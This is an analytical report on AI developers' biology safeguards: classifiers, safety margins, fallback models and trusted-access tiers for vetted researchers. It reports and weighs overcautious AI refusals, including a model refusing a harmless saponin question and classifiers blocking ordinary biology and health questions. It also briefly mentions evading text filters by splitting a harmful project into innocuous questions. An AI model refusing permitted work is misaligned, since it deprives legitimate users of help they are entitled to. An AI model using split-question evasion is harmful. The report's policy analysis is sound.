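# Do trusted-access tiers justify stricter public limits on AI help with biology?

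## Public defaults and trusted-access tiers in biology

General-purpose AI models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series can help with much of a biologist's work, from searching the literature to designing proteins. Some of that help would also serve a person trying to make a biological weapon. Such work is *dual-use*, meaning that it can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends, with no clear line between them. Both companies have responded by offering help with biology at two levels. The *public default* is the help with biology that a model gives any user the developer has not vetted. A *trusted-access tier* is a less restricted service for users or organisations that have passed the developer's vetting.

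Supporters of trusted-access tiers argue that they let a developer set stricter limits on public access without depriving scientists of a good tool. Critics answer that the tiers make blanket restrictions seem acceptable, shut out students and independent scientists, and leave users to prove that they are legitimate.

### One question from three people

In September 2026 Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, wrote a research question about saponin, a soap-like plant compound. Laboratories use it to break open the human cells in a patient's sample so that they can remove the human DNA and sequence the microbes. Quick and a colleague gave the question to six AI models, and the colleague reported the results in a blog post, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5, a generally available model, refused on biosecurity grounds.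 The older Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. One question is weak evidence of how often such refusals happen, and the post describes Claude's blocks as erratic even within a single release.

Suppose a student, a virologist with no institutional account and a drug company all ask the same thing. The student uses Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable public line of models. Fable will probably answer if the question looks like coursework, but the system sends questions that look like research to a weaker model. Anthropic said in *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September release announcement, that queries about life-science research and development would still go to its Opus models. The student might then get a decent answer or a refusal like the one Quick received.

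The public default applies to everyone the developer has not vetted, so an unvetted virologist gets the same help as a student, regardless of her training. She may have no way to get vetted on her own. For example, the application form in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable organisational affiliation.

The drug company is better placed than the student to get help. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen and Moderna among the customers for its specialised biology model. A company that passes Anthropic's vetting can use Claude Mythos 5.2, and its scientists would very likely get a full answer about saponin. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so the student and the company may be using the same model with different safeguards.

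### How a classifier enforces the default

Developers publish rules for users and can suspend the accounts of people who break them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) works this way and mentions real-time safeguards as an additional layer. These safeguards enforce the public default day to day, mainly through a *classifier*, a smaller automated system that decides whether to block a request or an answer.

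Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds its biology classifier. The company starts with a set of rules, which it calls the classifier's constitution, that separate allowed biology from safeguarded biology. Staff produce training data from those rules and train the classifier on it. To change what the classifier blocks, they edit the rules, produce new data and retrain. For an August 2026 update, they added detailed exceptions for benign uses and took comments from experts inside and outside the company. They then checked that the retrained classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

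Anthropic places biology requests on a range from clearly benign to clearly harmful. The classifier's *decision boundary* is the point on that range past which it blocks requests. The blocked side includes clearly harmful requests and dual-use ones, among which Anthropic counts virology, toxicology and molecular design. It also includes a band of requests that are very likely benign, called the *safety margin*. Anthropic blocks these because the classifier can make mistakes and people may disguise dangerous requests as ordinary ones. At Fable 5's launch, the margin was so wide that the classifier blocked almost all biology requests. The August update narrowed it, and biology-related blocks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's testing.

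A classifier produces a *false positive* when it blocks a harmless request and a *false negative* when it lets through a request it should block. Moving the boundary between allowed and blocked requests trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 biology requests arrive and ten of them come from people who want help with a weapon. The classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 according to how closely it resembles restricted work. With the boundary at 50, it stops nine of the ten and also blocks 600 harmless requests. If the developer lowers the boundary to 20, the classifier stops all ten but blocks 3,000 harmless requests, which means one fewer false negative and 2,400 more false positives.

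Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the tenth request could have led to, which is why Anthropic's reasoning starts from the possibility of a catastrophe. Even with the boundary at 50, only nine of the 609 blocked requests are harmful. When misuse is rare, nearly everyone a classifier blocks is innocent, even if the classifier is quite good.

Retraining can partly ease this trade-off. A classifier that better separates benign from dual-use requests will give the harmless ones lower scores, so the developer can block fewer of them while still catching nine of the ten. Anthropic credits its August improvement to such progress, but its announcement gives a figure for the drop in blocks and none for false negatives. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the drop came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

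When a system blocks a request, it may give no answer (a *refusal*) or pass the request to a less capable model (a *fallback*). When the classifier fired on Fable 5, the request went to Opus 5, which Anthropic judged less able to help a malicious user. Fallback makes a wide safety margin easier to defend, because a user whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer, though from a less capable model. It is also a nuisance for scientists, because their results may come from a mixture of models. The vendor IntuitionLabs advises laboratories to log fallback events and the exact model that answered, and to repeat any analysis that matters.

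Falling back to a weaker model works only while that model is useful but not capable enough to be dangerous, and the weaker models keep improving. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6% on a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, compared with 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. According to the September notice to users quoted on bede.im, Opus 5.5 "is more capable and has stronger safeguards as a result". If Fable's classifier sends a question down to such a model, that model's safeguards could block it again.

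### Why the text of a request is not enough

Biology requests are hard to sort by content because beneficial and harmful projects can share steps. Anthropic gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who saw only one request from the middle of the captopril work would see an attempt to isolate a toxin. The scientist and a poisoner differ in what they intend to do next, which the request may not reveal. Someone with bad intentions can also invent a respectable project, and an honest researcher may not think to mention one.

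Anthropic explained in September that Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities, while requests to write exploits for them go to an Opus model. The company has so far not separated tasks this way in biology, where it restricts research and development as a whole.

Better classifiers can do only so much for researchers, because Anthropic counts a blocked question as a false positive only if its written rules allow the question. Blocking a patient's question about a blood test is an error, but blocking a vaccine researcher's question about virology is intended, because the rules cover dual-use work whoever is asking. The false-positive rate could fall to zero and she would still be blocked. To let her through, the developer must either loosen the rules for everyone or learn something about her that isn't in her question.

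### What the tiers unlock

With a trusted-access tier, the developer gets the missing information by checking who the applicants are and what they want the model for, then applies looser safeguards to their accounts. Anthropic was already exempting some manually vetted users from its classifiers in 2025, before the current programmes began. These are the main biology tiers at the end of 2026.

| Tier | Developer | What it unlocks |
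|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI | The company's mainline models, for biology work described in an approved application |
| GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI | A separate model built for life-science research |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Anthropic | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards more permissive for biology |

GPT-Rosalind gives its users a separate model as well as broader permissions. When it launched in April, OpenAI reported that the model beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on six of the eleven tasks in LABBench2, a benchmark of research skills such as literature retrieval and protocol design. Anthropic's programme changes only the safeguards, since the public already uses Mythos's underlying model.

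The value of looser safeguards depends on the work. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Anthropic reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. A scientist whose work resembled that test would hardly notice the safeguards, but a protein designer would, because molecular design is among the subjects that Fable passes to a weaker model. The stakes are considerable in protein design, since Anthropic found that nearly half of the binding proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets worked in the laboratory, compared with the 10–15% typical of the field.

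Vetted users still face some limits. OpenAI's help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says selected institutions will get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but anything associated with weaponisation will stay blocked. Vetted users also accept more scrutiny. OpenAI continues to monitor their use for abuse, and Anthropic by default keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

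### Whether the tier justifies the default

Discussions of these programmes often conflate three questions: whether developers should offer a vetted tier, whether the public default should be strict, and whether having a tier justifies a stricter default than the developer could otherwise defend. This report addresses the third.

A biologist may welcome the Life Sciences Verification Program and still think that Fable blocks too much for everybody else. Someone else may think the danger justifies a strict default even without a tier. Anthropic took roughly that position when it launched Fable 5, blocking almost all biology because misuse could be catastrophic. *Claude accelerates protein design*, which Anthropic published in August, still described an access programme for scientists as something to come. If that reasoning is sound, the strict default is justified even without the tier, though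 the tier is a welcome improvement.

OpenAI comes closer to using its trusted-access tier to justify public limits. It concedes that its standard safeguards hinder some researchers with beneficial aims, and it presents trusted access as the way to balance robust safeguards against progress in the life sciences. This kind of argument matters for restrictions that would hinder science too much if they applied to everyone, but that become acceptable once the most affected researchers can get access through the tier.

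Two quantities determine how much of the benefit lost to public limits a trusted-access tier restores. *Coverage* is the share of legitimate restricted work, weighted by value, whose users can get into the tier. *Friction* is the share of a vetted user's benefit lost to applications, delay, monitoring and cost. If coverage is 60% and friction is 25%, the tier restores 45% of the lost benefit (0.60 × 0.75), leaving 55% unrecovered.

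We have to weigh that remaining loss against the misuse that the strict default prevents. The amount prevented depends partly on *uplift*, which is how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm. It also depends on *diversion*, the share of misuse that a strict default does not stop because the user gets help elsewhere or passes vetting. Some help is available elsewhere, since open-weight models answered Quick's question. But that question was harmless, so their good answers don't show how much those models could help someone build a weapon.

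## The case for stricter defaults once a vetted route exists

The argument for pairing a strict public default with a trusted-access tier has three premises:

1. A person's identity and purpose tell a developer things about the risk of a request that its text does not.
2. If the developer checks identity and purpose, the people doing the most valuable restricted work can leave the anonymous pool and join the tier.
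3. Blocking requests from the anonymous pool then costs less, because less valuable work remains in it.

Supporters conclude that a developer with a tier can justify a stricter default than it could without one.

### What vetting adds

The first premise follows from the difficulty of judging requests by their text, since honest and malicious users can send the same one. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that developers should rely on evidence that is harder to fake than a conversation, such as an identity check, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate.

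Wybitul adds that if a system answers every ordinary-looking question, a person can get help with a harmful project by splitting it into questions that each look harmless. A filter that relies only on the text can't prevent this without also blocking honest people who ask the same questions.

The developers check things that a single request could not reveal. Before Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers in 2025, it looked at whether their organisations were legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected information. Information security matters because anyone who steals an account gets its owner's permissions. OpenAI says its application helps it tell "credible, well-governed life-sciences users from actors without a legitimate scientific need".

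*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests a similar scheme for cybersecurity, in which AI developers block most users' requests for dual-use hacking help but answer those from authorised security researchers. This would require a request classifier that is accurate and hard to get round, and a system for identifying and monitoring the researchers.

If vetting admits honest users at a higher rate than malicious ones, the people left outside the tier are more likely to be malicious. For illustration, suppose 100,000 people want help with restricted biology and 100 of them, or one in 1,000, mean harm. Vetting admits 80% of the honest people and 5% of the malicious ones. The tier then has about 79,900 honest users and five malicious ones, so about one in 16,000 is malicious. Outside it are about 20,000 honest people and 95 malicious ones, so roughly one in 210 is malicious. Blocking everyone outside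 the tier would still stop 95 of the 100 malicious users, but it would affect only a fifth as many honest people as blocking everyone would if there were no tier.

The result depends heavily on how many honest people get in. If vetting admitted only 10% of them, about 90,000 would remain outside, and the malicious share would be one in 950, almost the same as before. Even with 80% admitted, more than 99% of the people blocked would be honest.

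### Weighing prevented harm against lost work

Whether it is worth blocking so many honest people depends on how much harm the others could do. A simple formula puts the two sides on one scale. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured its terms well enough to compute a real answer. The terms are:

- *M*, the expected harm from answering everyone. This is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, counting only the harm that the AI's help adds.
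- *V*, the value lost if the developer blocks all legitimate restricted use and offers no tier.
- *c*, *f* and *d*, which stand for coverage, friction and diversion as defined earlier.

A strict default pays when

(1 − *d*)*M* > *V*[1 − *c*(1 − *f*)]

The left side is the harm that the default prevents, and the right side is the lost value that the tier fails to restore.

Suppose that *V* is 100, *M* is 50 and friction is 0.1. With coverage of 0.8, the tier restores 72 of the 100 units of lost value (0.8 × 0.9), so the strict default leaves 28 units lost. The table shows how the result changes with coverage and diversion.

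| Situation | Coverage | Diversion | Harm prevented | Value lost | Does strictness pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide tier | 0.8 | 0 | 50 | 28 | Yes |
| Narrow tier | 0.3 | 0 | 50 | 73 | No |
| Wide tier, half of misuse diverted | 0.8 | 0.5 | 25 | 28 | No, narrowly |
| No tier open yet | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 | No |

The strict default breaks even at about 56% coverage if no misuse goes elsewhere, and at about 83% if half of it does.

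The formula also shows how dangerous open access must be to justify stricter limits. With no diversion, *M* has to exceed 100 if there is no tier, 73 if the tier is narrow and 28 if it is wide. A wide tier therefore lowers the danger a developer has to establish, but it is not evidence that *M* exceeds 28, which the developer still has to show.

That is hard to do, because most of *M* may come from an unlikely catastrophe. Suppose there is a 90% chance that open access would do 5 units of harm and a 10% chance that it would do 500. The expected harm is 54.5, and 50 of that comes from the less likely case. A developer who thought that case half as likely would get about 30. Estimates this sensitive rest largely on judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of Anthropic's findings on chemical and biological risk, says the company relies largely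 on subjective evidence and recommends independent verification.

Falling back to a weaker model lowers *V*. If the weaker model's answers preserve 40% of the value, *V* drops from 100 to 60. The loss under the narrow tier in the table then falls from 73 to about 44, and the strict default becomes worthwhile. But the weaker model may also help the people the developer is worried about. If they get a fifth of what they wanted from it, diversion is 0.2, and the default prevents only 40 units of harm and is no longer worthwhile.

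### The developers' reasons

Anthropic had no biology tier open when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, so it could not have used the argument above to defend its broad blocks. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says the priority was to release the model safely as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". The company had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer certain this was enough, because its models had become better at real scientific tasks and it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research.

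In August Anthropic described the alternative it had rejected, which was to hold Fable 5 back until the safeguards were more precise and delay general access by "weeks or months". The company was therefore comparing broad blocks with no release at all. On that comparison, biologists lose very little, because they would not have had Fable 5 during the delay either. Everyone else gets a better model sooner, and biologists could keep using the Opus models in the meantime.

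This is a good argument for a temporary restriction, but it gets weaker with time. Once the developer has had the weeks or months it needed, the comparison is between a broad default and a narrower one. In August Anthropic still said that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". When Fable 5.1 came out in September with research still restricted, Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in its access programme, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Coverage must still have been low, so the danger of open access had to be the main justification for the default.

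OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published a year before Fable 5, says that the default for the general public will "intentionally err on the side of caution". On dual-use subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, the company trains its models to offer high-level insights that an expert can use while leaving out the detail a novice would need to cause harm. In the same post, OpenAI also promises "maximally helpful models" for vetted institutions.

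An answer with the practical detail removed is more useful than a refusal, so this approach also lowers *V*, though unevenly. An experienced virologist may need only the outline of a method, whereas a graduate student troubleshooting a first experiment needs the kind of detail that OpenAI withholds.

OpenAI says it isn't acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It also concedes that its assessments of what models can do rest on assumptions that are hard to test, and that these assessments can't definitively predict misuse. Both statements are reasonable, since waiting for proof could mean waiting for the catastrophe. But together they mean OpenAI sets *M* by judgement, and someone who judged the danger differently could accept all of its reasoning and still want a looser default.

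OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says that frontier AI should "meaningfully advantage" the institutions that prevent, detect and respond to biological threats, and that trusted access is how to get advanced capabilities to them. If vetted users build better vaccines or detection systems, they reduce the damage from any attack, including one planned without AI. This is a strong reason to open a trusted-access tier, even if the public default is loose. It supports a strict default only if defenders would lose their advantage once attackers had the same tools. That depends on how much the public model would help attackers and whether they could get similar help elsewhere.

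### Proposals for specialised biological tools

Researchers outside the companies have also argued for vetted access, mainly for specialised tools trained on biological data such as protein or genome sequences. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) is the most detailed of these proposals. It was written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. It sorts tools into four levels of risk and matches each level to a type of user. The requirements also depend on whether users can download the whole tool or only use it through a service the developer hosts and oversees.

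| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full tool | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

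The checks become more demanding at each step. A developer might accept an institutional email address or membership of a relevant group as evidence that a user is legitimate. It could ask for a video call, a government identity document or a list of publications to establish a reason for access. For a specific project, it might look at grant documents or speak to someone else at the institution.

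Carter and Butchello's framework relaxes its requirements by one level for hosted tools because the host can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place. This matters for Claude and GPT, which are hosted. Carter and Butchello did not write the framework for general-purpose models, but a version for them would leave low-risk biology open to everyone, require proof of identity and affiliation for medium-risk help, and also require a stated reason only for high-risk help. This would be more gradual than combining a public default that treats all research alike with a single tier for approved organisations.

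The framework also gives equitable access the same weight as security. Carter and Butchello want anyone with a legitimate use to have access, and they report that the usual measures of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions. Several people they interviewed asked for flexible criteria, and one wanted a human reviewer rather than automated checks to assess applicants, changes that would give more legitimate users access.

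Jaime Yassif, writing for NTI in early 2026, made a similar point about the biological data that developers use to train specialised models. She argued that restrictions on data "cannot be an all-or-nothing approach" and that the protection should match the risk.

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an April 2026 blog post by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, recommends trusted-access programmes for powerful dual-use biological models, with identity checks like those banks make on their customers. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published the post, which gives its authors' own views. For general-purpose models, the post makes the much narrower suggestion that developers should extend their safeguards to requests for help with modifying biological models in dual-use ways, and might offer that help through a trusted-access tier.

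The GovAI paper also calls for governments to require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. It suggests that such physical checks may hold up better than refusals by AI models, but favours using both. If screening works well, however, it lowers *M*, because fewer of the people who get help from a model could go on to make anything. A strict default would then prevent less harm.

These authors support checking who uses the riskiest tools, but none of them proposes blocking most biology help for everyone outside a trusted-access tier. Supporters of a default as broad as Fable 5's therefore can't simply cite them as agreeing.

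### How strict a default a tier can justify

A trusted-access tier does not justify every restriction that a developer might place on the public. Wybitul distinguishes two uses of verification. If a developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, no legitimate user is worse off, because a researcher can still accept the refusal or get verified and receive an answer. This need not reduce safety either, provided that the checks deter nearly all malicious applicants. But if the developer starts asking for verification where it used to answer freely, legitimate users are worse off even if the system works perfectly, because they now have to get verified.

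Which of these describes a real programme depends on what the developer would have done without the tier. If Anthropic would have blocked virology on its public models anyway, its programme is a pure gain for virologists. If it would have answered most of their questions, all virologists lost access under the stricter default, and the programme restores it for only some of them. The order of events can hide this difference, because any tier that opens after a strict default is in place looks like a gain.

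Wybitul thinks that in pathogen biology, the benefits of requiring verification for material that is now open outweigh the drawbacks. The paper considers a deliberately crude system that requires verification for every question related to pathogens. Using Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, it estimates that only 0.85% of queries would face added friction. It compares this with the roughly 0.5% of queries that Constitutional Classifiers, a safety system developed at Anthropic, wrongly refuse.

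By this estimate, most people would never notice the system, but we can infer little about *V* from it. It weights all queries equally, so a request to tidy up an email counts as much as a question about a vaccine. The affected 0.85% could include most of what a virologist asks. The estimate also treats verification as an inconvenience, but people who can't get verified are effectively blocked. Wybitul accepts that some certificates don't exist in every country and suggests that developers approve the affected researchers by hand until they find a better solution.

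Coverage also differs between kinds of request. Suppose the 100 units of value and 50 units of harm in the earlier example come from two sources. Professional research accounts for 60 units of value and 45 of harm, and the tier covers 80% of it. Everyday questions from patients, students and curious people account for the other 40 units of value and 5 of harm, and the tier covers none of them because these people have no reason to apply or cannot qualify. Friction is still 0.1, and there is no diversion.

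With the tier in place, blocking professional research loses about 17 units of value and prevents 45 units of harm, so it is worthwhile. Without the tier, it would lose 60 units of value and not be worthwhile, so the tier does justify this part of the default. Blocking everyday questions loses 40 units of value to prevent 5 units of harm. A developer that blocked both would lose about 57 units of value to prevent 50 units of harm, and would do better to block only the research.

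A tier therefore justifies stricter public limits on the kinds of work its users do, but not a wide safety margin, which mostly affects people who will never join. A developer can still defend such a margin by citing classifier mistakes and disguised requests, but must base that defence on the harm the margin prevents. Anthropic's August update moved the default in the direction this reasoning supports, unblocking many health and classroom questions while keeping professional research blocked.

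One answer supporters give to the demand for proportion is that a developer should start strict and widen access later, because it can relax a default but can't undo an attack. Anthropic planned in June to begin its biology programme with a small number of researchers and expand it while improving the safeguards. Under the formula, this approach is justified if the wait is short. Suppose that *V* and *M* are yearly amounts, and that a tier with 80% coverage opens six months after the strict default begins. In the first year the default causes 64 units of loss and prevents 50. Over two years it causes 92 and prevents 100, so it eventually prevents more than it causes. If the tier opened after a year instead, the two-year loss would be 128, more than the 100 prevented. Research delayed by a strict default also can't always be made up later, particularly for patients waiting for a treatment.

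Another answer is that the danger justifies a strict default with or without a tier, which in the example requires *M* to be above 100. That may be right if the worst case is a pandemic, but the argument for the default then depends only on the evidence of danger.

Supporters can also answer that the tier's coverage can grow. Researchers have little reason to apply while the public model answers their questions, so a stricter default will bring more of them into the tier. Developers can also make joining easier. Wybitul notes that commercial services can verify a person's identity for less than $2, and proposes this kind of check for moderate-risk subjects, reserving biosafety certificates for high-risk ones. Independent scientists and students could pass an identity check, though many couldn't show an institutional affiliation.

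Lighter vetting admits more honest users but may also let in more malicious ones. If *V* is 100, *M* is 50, and light vetting gives coverage of 0.8, friction of 0.1 and diversion of 0.3, the strict default prevents 35 units of harm, while honest users lose 28 units of value. Tougher vetting might cut diversion to 0.1 but reduce coverage to 0.5 and raise friction to 0.2. The default would then prevent 45 units of harm, but honest users would lose 60 units of value, turning a net gain of 7 into a net loss of 15.

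## The case against: blanket restriction and the burden of proof

The argument for pairing a strict default with a tier assumes that the developer weighs harm against lost work and corrects the default when the balance changes. Critics raise four objections. They argue that a tier removes the pressure to fix the public default (legitimisation) and that developers have not shown enough danger to justify their limits (burden of proof). They also object that the losses fall on people who cannot get into the tier (exclusion) and that a few companies end up deciding which research goes ahead (dependence). The objections are separate, so someone convinced of the danger can still object to who gets left out.

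### Legitimisation

A developer has most reason to fix an overcautious classifier when users complain, cancel or switch to a competitor. Complaints from drug companies and large institutes probably matter most, because these customers pay the most. Once a trusted-access tier gives them what they need, the remaining complaints come from students, small laboratories and people who pay for their own subscriptions. The developer loses less by ignoring these users, so it could leave an emergency restriction in place after the emergency has ended.

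This objection has no well-known author, but some users have come close to making it. A biomedical researcher whose work the safeguards had interrupted started a thread on OpenAI's community forum titled *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. The researcher had reported a similar problem about a year earlier, but this time the blocking message suggested that eligible researchers apply for trusted access. The long wait fits the objection, but it has other possible explanations. The classifier may have been hard to fix, and OpenAI's models became more capable during that year.

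If the objection is right, the public model's rate of blocking harmless questions should stop falling after a tier opens, or fall more slowly. Improvements should reach vetted accounts first and public ones later, if at all. Questions that the public model used to answer should become restricted to the tier. A supporter could predict the opposite, since the developer could use vetted researchers' requests as examples of legitimate work to train a more precise classifier.

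Questions that nobody considers dual-use, such as a patient's question about a blood test, are a better test of the objection than whether public limits tighten after a tier opens. Limits may tighten because a new model is more dangerous than the last. Greater danger in virology justifies blocking more virology questions, but it is a poor reason to keep wrongly blocking questions about blood tests. Anthropic's August update greatly reduced such mistakes, but it came before the company's programme had enrolled anyone, so it is weak evidence of what happens once the largest customers are satisfied.

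One reply is that most customers will never join a tier and can still switch to another service. Three people in the forum thread said they might cancel or switch. That would put pressure on a company only if enough customers did the same, and Wybitul estimates that questions about pathogens make up less than 1% of Claude's use. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says a company's ability to treat its users so badly and still lead the market is a sign of concentrated power.

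Bad publicity may put more pressure on developers than lost sales do. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) present 542 biology questions written by experts at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and elsewhere. They also run a public tracker showing how often each model refuses the risky questions and how often it answers the harmless ones. A developer that blocks too much will look bad on the tracker even if all its large customers are happy.

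However, the benchmark counts a refusal as correct when a general user asks a dual-use question. A company therefore scores better by turning away a virologist who has no way to get vetted. The tracker pressures developers to narrow the safety margin but not to loosen their rules on dual-use research.

### Burden of proof

Other critics think that developers never justified the default. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist from June 2026, makes this case most fully. The biologist argues that all technology is dual-use, so it isn't enough to show that a model could help someone do harm. Whoever wants the restriction must show that this technology has an unusually bad balance of harm and benefit. The biologist adds that companies generally build products to meet demand, so we should presume that such a product is not dangerous enough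 to restrict in advance. In the biologist's view, overturning that presumption would take data rather than a vivid story about a catastrophe.

According to the biologist, Anthropic has not supplied the data to support its claims about biological risk. Outsiders cannot inspect the tests behind those claims, so the biologist looked at BioMysteryBench, an Anthropic benchmark on analyzing biological data that people can apply to see. In one question, the task was to identify which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes belonged to a mouse. In another, a sample that was supposed to contain a particular bacterium contained a fungus instead.

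These errors are a good reason to want outside checks on the unpublished tests, though the biologist concedes those tests could be perfectly fine. The errors are weak evidence about the danger itself, because BioMysteryBench does not measure danger and a badly made test can understate a model's abilities as easily as overstate them.

The best reply is that how much evidence we should demand depends on how much harm a mistake could do. The biologist points out that India and Turkey control medicines more loosely than the United States without many people dying from their misuse. But a dangerous medicine mostly harms the people who take it, and regulators can withdraw it once they notice the harm. A pandemic could kill very many people before anyone could learn from it.

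Suppose that a catastrophe would do 500 units of harm and that a strict default would certainly prevent it. If the default does 100 units of harm through lost research, it is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 20%. If the catastrophe would do 5,000 units of harm, the threshold falls to 2%. A developer can therefore act on a danger that it thinks unlikely, and a trusted-access tier that admits many researchers lowers the threshold further because less research is lost.

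The developer still needs some evidence that its model would add to what an attacker can already do. If severity alone were enough, a company could justify any restriction by imagining a bad enough disaster, which is what the biologist complains about. Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give malicious actors capabilities they could not find anywhere else.

Anthropic also cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. This is evidence that dangerous actors exist, but it supports careful vetting more than blocking the public, because a government can pass for a legitimate institution more easily than most applicants can.

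The biologist also expects AI capabilities to grow gradually, leaving time to respond to real problems as they appear. That is reassuring only if the harm grows gradually too, and the first serious attack could be very large. The biologist further argues that slow experiments limit how fast biology can advance, so extra intelligence can't speed it up as much as Anthropic supposes. If so, the models would help both attackers and drug developers less, and blocking them would sacrifice fewer benefits. The biologist nonetheless thinks frontier models could save millions of lives.

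The post is about government regulation and Fable 5's blocks, and does not discuss trusted access. Under a trusted-access tier, the developer has to justify its rule, and a user who wants an exception has to show that she qualifies. A research institute that locks its pathogen laboratory should be able to explain why, and can then reasonably ask visitors for a badge. If it also locks the canteen, letting visitors apply for a badge does not justify that lock.

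Some responses to complaints treat the two burdens as one. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a forum thread about OpenAI's coding agent, replies pointed users to the trusted-access application. That helps eligible researchers whose work is dual-use, but it doesn't address whether the classifier should have blocked the users' work at all. In the other forum thread, someone who only wanted a finished manuscript checked for spelling had tried and failed to register as an individual researcher.

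A scientist can show a passport, a degree certificate and a list of publications, but no document proves that she has no bad intentions. Marshall and colleagues, who favour verified access, list the difficulty of verifying intent among its main problems, along with shared credentials and faked identities. Developers partly address this by relying on institutions to vouch for their scientists and supervise them. An honest scientist without a suitable institution may therefore be unable to meet the burden of proof.

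### Exclusion

OpenAI says its special access programme is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Such an agreement has some security value because it gives OpenAI an identifiable organisation to hold responsible. But whether a university has one also depends on its budget. A virologist in Taiwan wrote on the forum that their university had no institutional account and no money for one, so they paid for a personal account and could not get vetted.

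After OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind only to selected users, Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation raised fair access, among other concerns, in *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026). Scientists disagree about similar limits on specialised biology tools. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, which summarises a feature in *Nature*, reports that some experts favour strict gatekeeping, while others fear that badly designed safeguards would hold back researchers in poorer settings, who rely on open-source software to study disease.

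A policy can have the greatest total benefit and still treat some people badly. Suppose 100 researchers do restricted work, but only 90 belong to institutions that can join a trusted-access tier. The developer can combine a strict default with a tier, or it can set a moderate default for everyone. Suppose also that both options prevent the same amount of misuse.

| Policy | Loss to each of the 90 affiliated researchers | Loss to each of the 10 unaffiliated researchers | Total loss |
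|---|---|---|---|
| Strict default with a tier | 1 | 30 | 390 |
| Moderate default for everyone | 5 | 5 | 500 |

Someone who cares only about the total loss will choose the tier. But the tier leaves ten people with 77% of that loss, and someone who thinks a small group shouldn't bear most of the burden of protecting everyone may prefer the moderate default. Compared with that default, the 90 researchers gain 360 units under the tier and the other ten lose 250. The 90 could in principle compensate the ten and still come out ahead, for instance if their fees paid for staff to vet unaffiliated applicants by hand, but without such an arrangement the ten are worse off.

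Measuring coverage by the value of the work can hide this problem. A tier that admitted the best-funded laboratories could cover 80% of restricted research by value and still leave out most of the virologists in some countries. Those virologists may also have the most to gain from AI help. The researcher who started the forum thread argued that AI tools could reduce the disadvantages scientists face in countries such as Brazil, where equipment, software and institutional resources are already unequal.

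Even researchers who apply through an institution are not guaranteed access. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give researchers AI models or computing power, including Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Five limited eligibility to certain types of institution. Most of the programmes provide credits or subscriptions rather than looser safeguards, so the figure describes academic access in general.

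Lavinda also followed a single award, a 25-person workspace at a US university whose policy required approval even for free AI tools. Eighteen days after Lavinda asked for approval, the university had sent only an automated receipt. One case can't show how common such delays are, but it illustrates how researchers with identical awards could get unequal access because one university handles approvals better than another.

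Supporters can reply that closing the tier would not help the people it excludes. That is true if the developer would keep the strict public default anyway, but not if it needs the tier to justify that default. Even if the default never changes, the tier may put excluded researchers at a disadvantage, since they compete with vetted scientists for grants and to publish first.

A more constructive reply is to admit more people. A PhD student in the United States suggested on the forum that OpenAI vet individuals once a year, using a background check, evidence of work in the field, a publication check and a questionnaire. These checks could establish that someone is a real scientist, but they would not provide supervision afterwards. Marshall and colleagues recommend dual-use access for verified scientists "with institutional oversight", a condition that would still exclude people who work alone.

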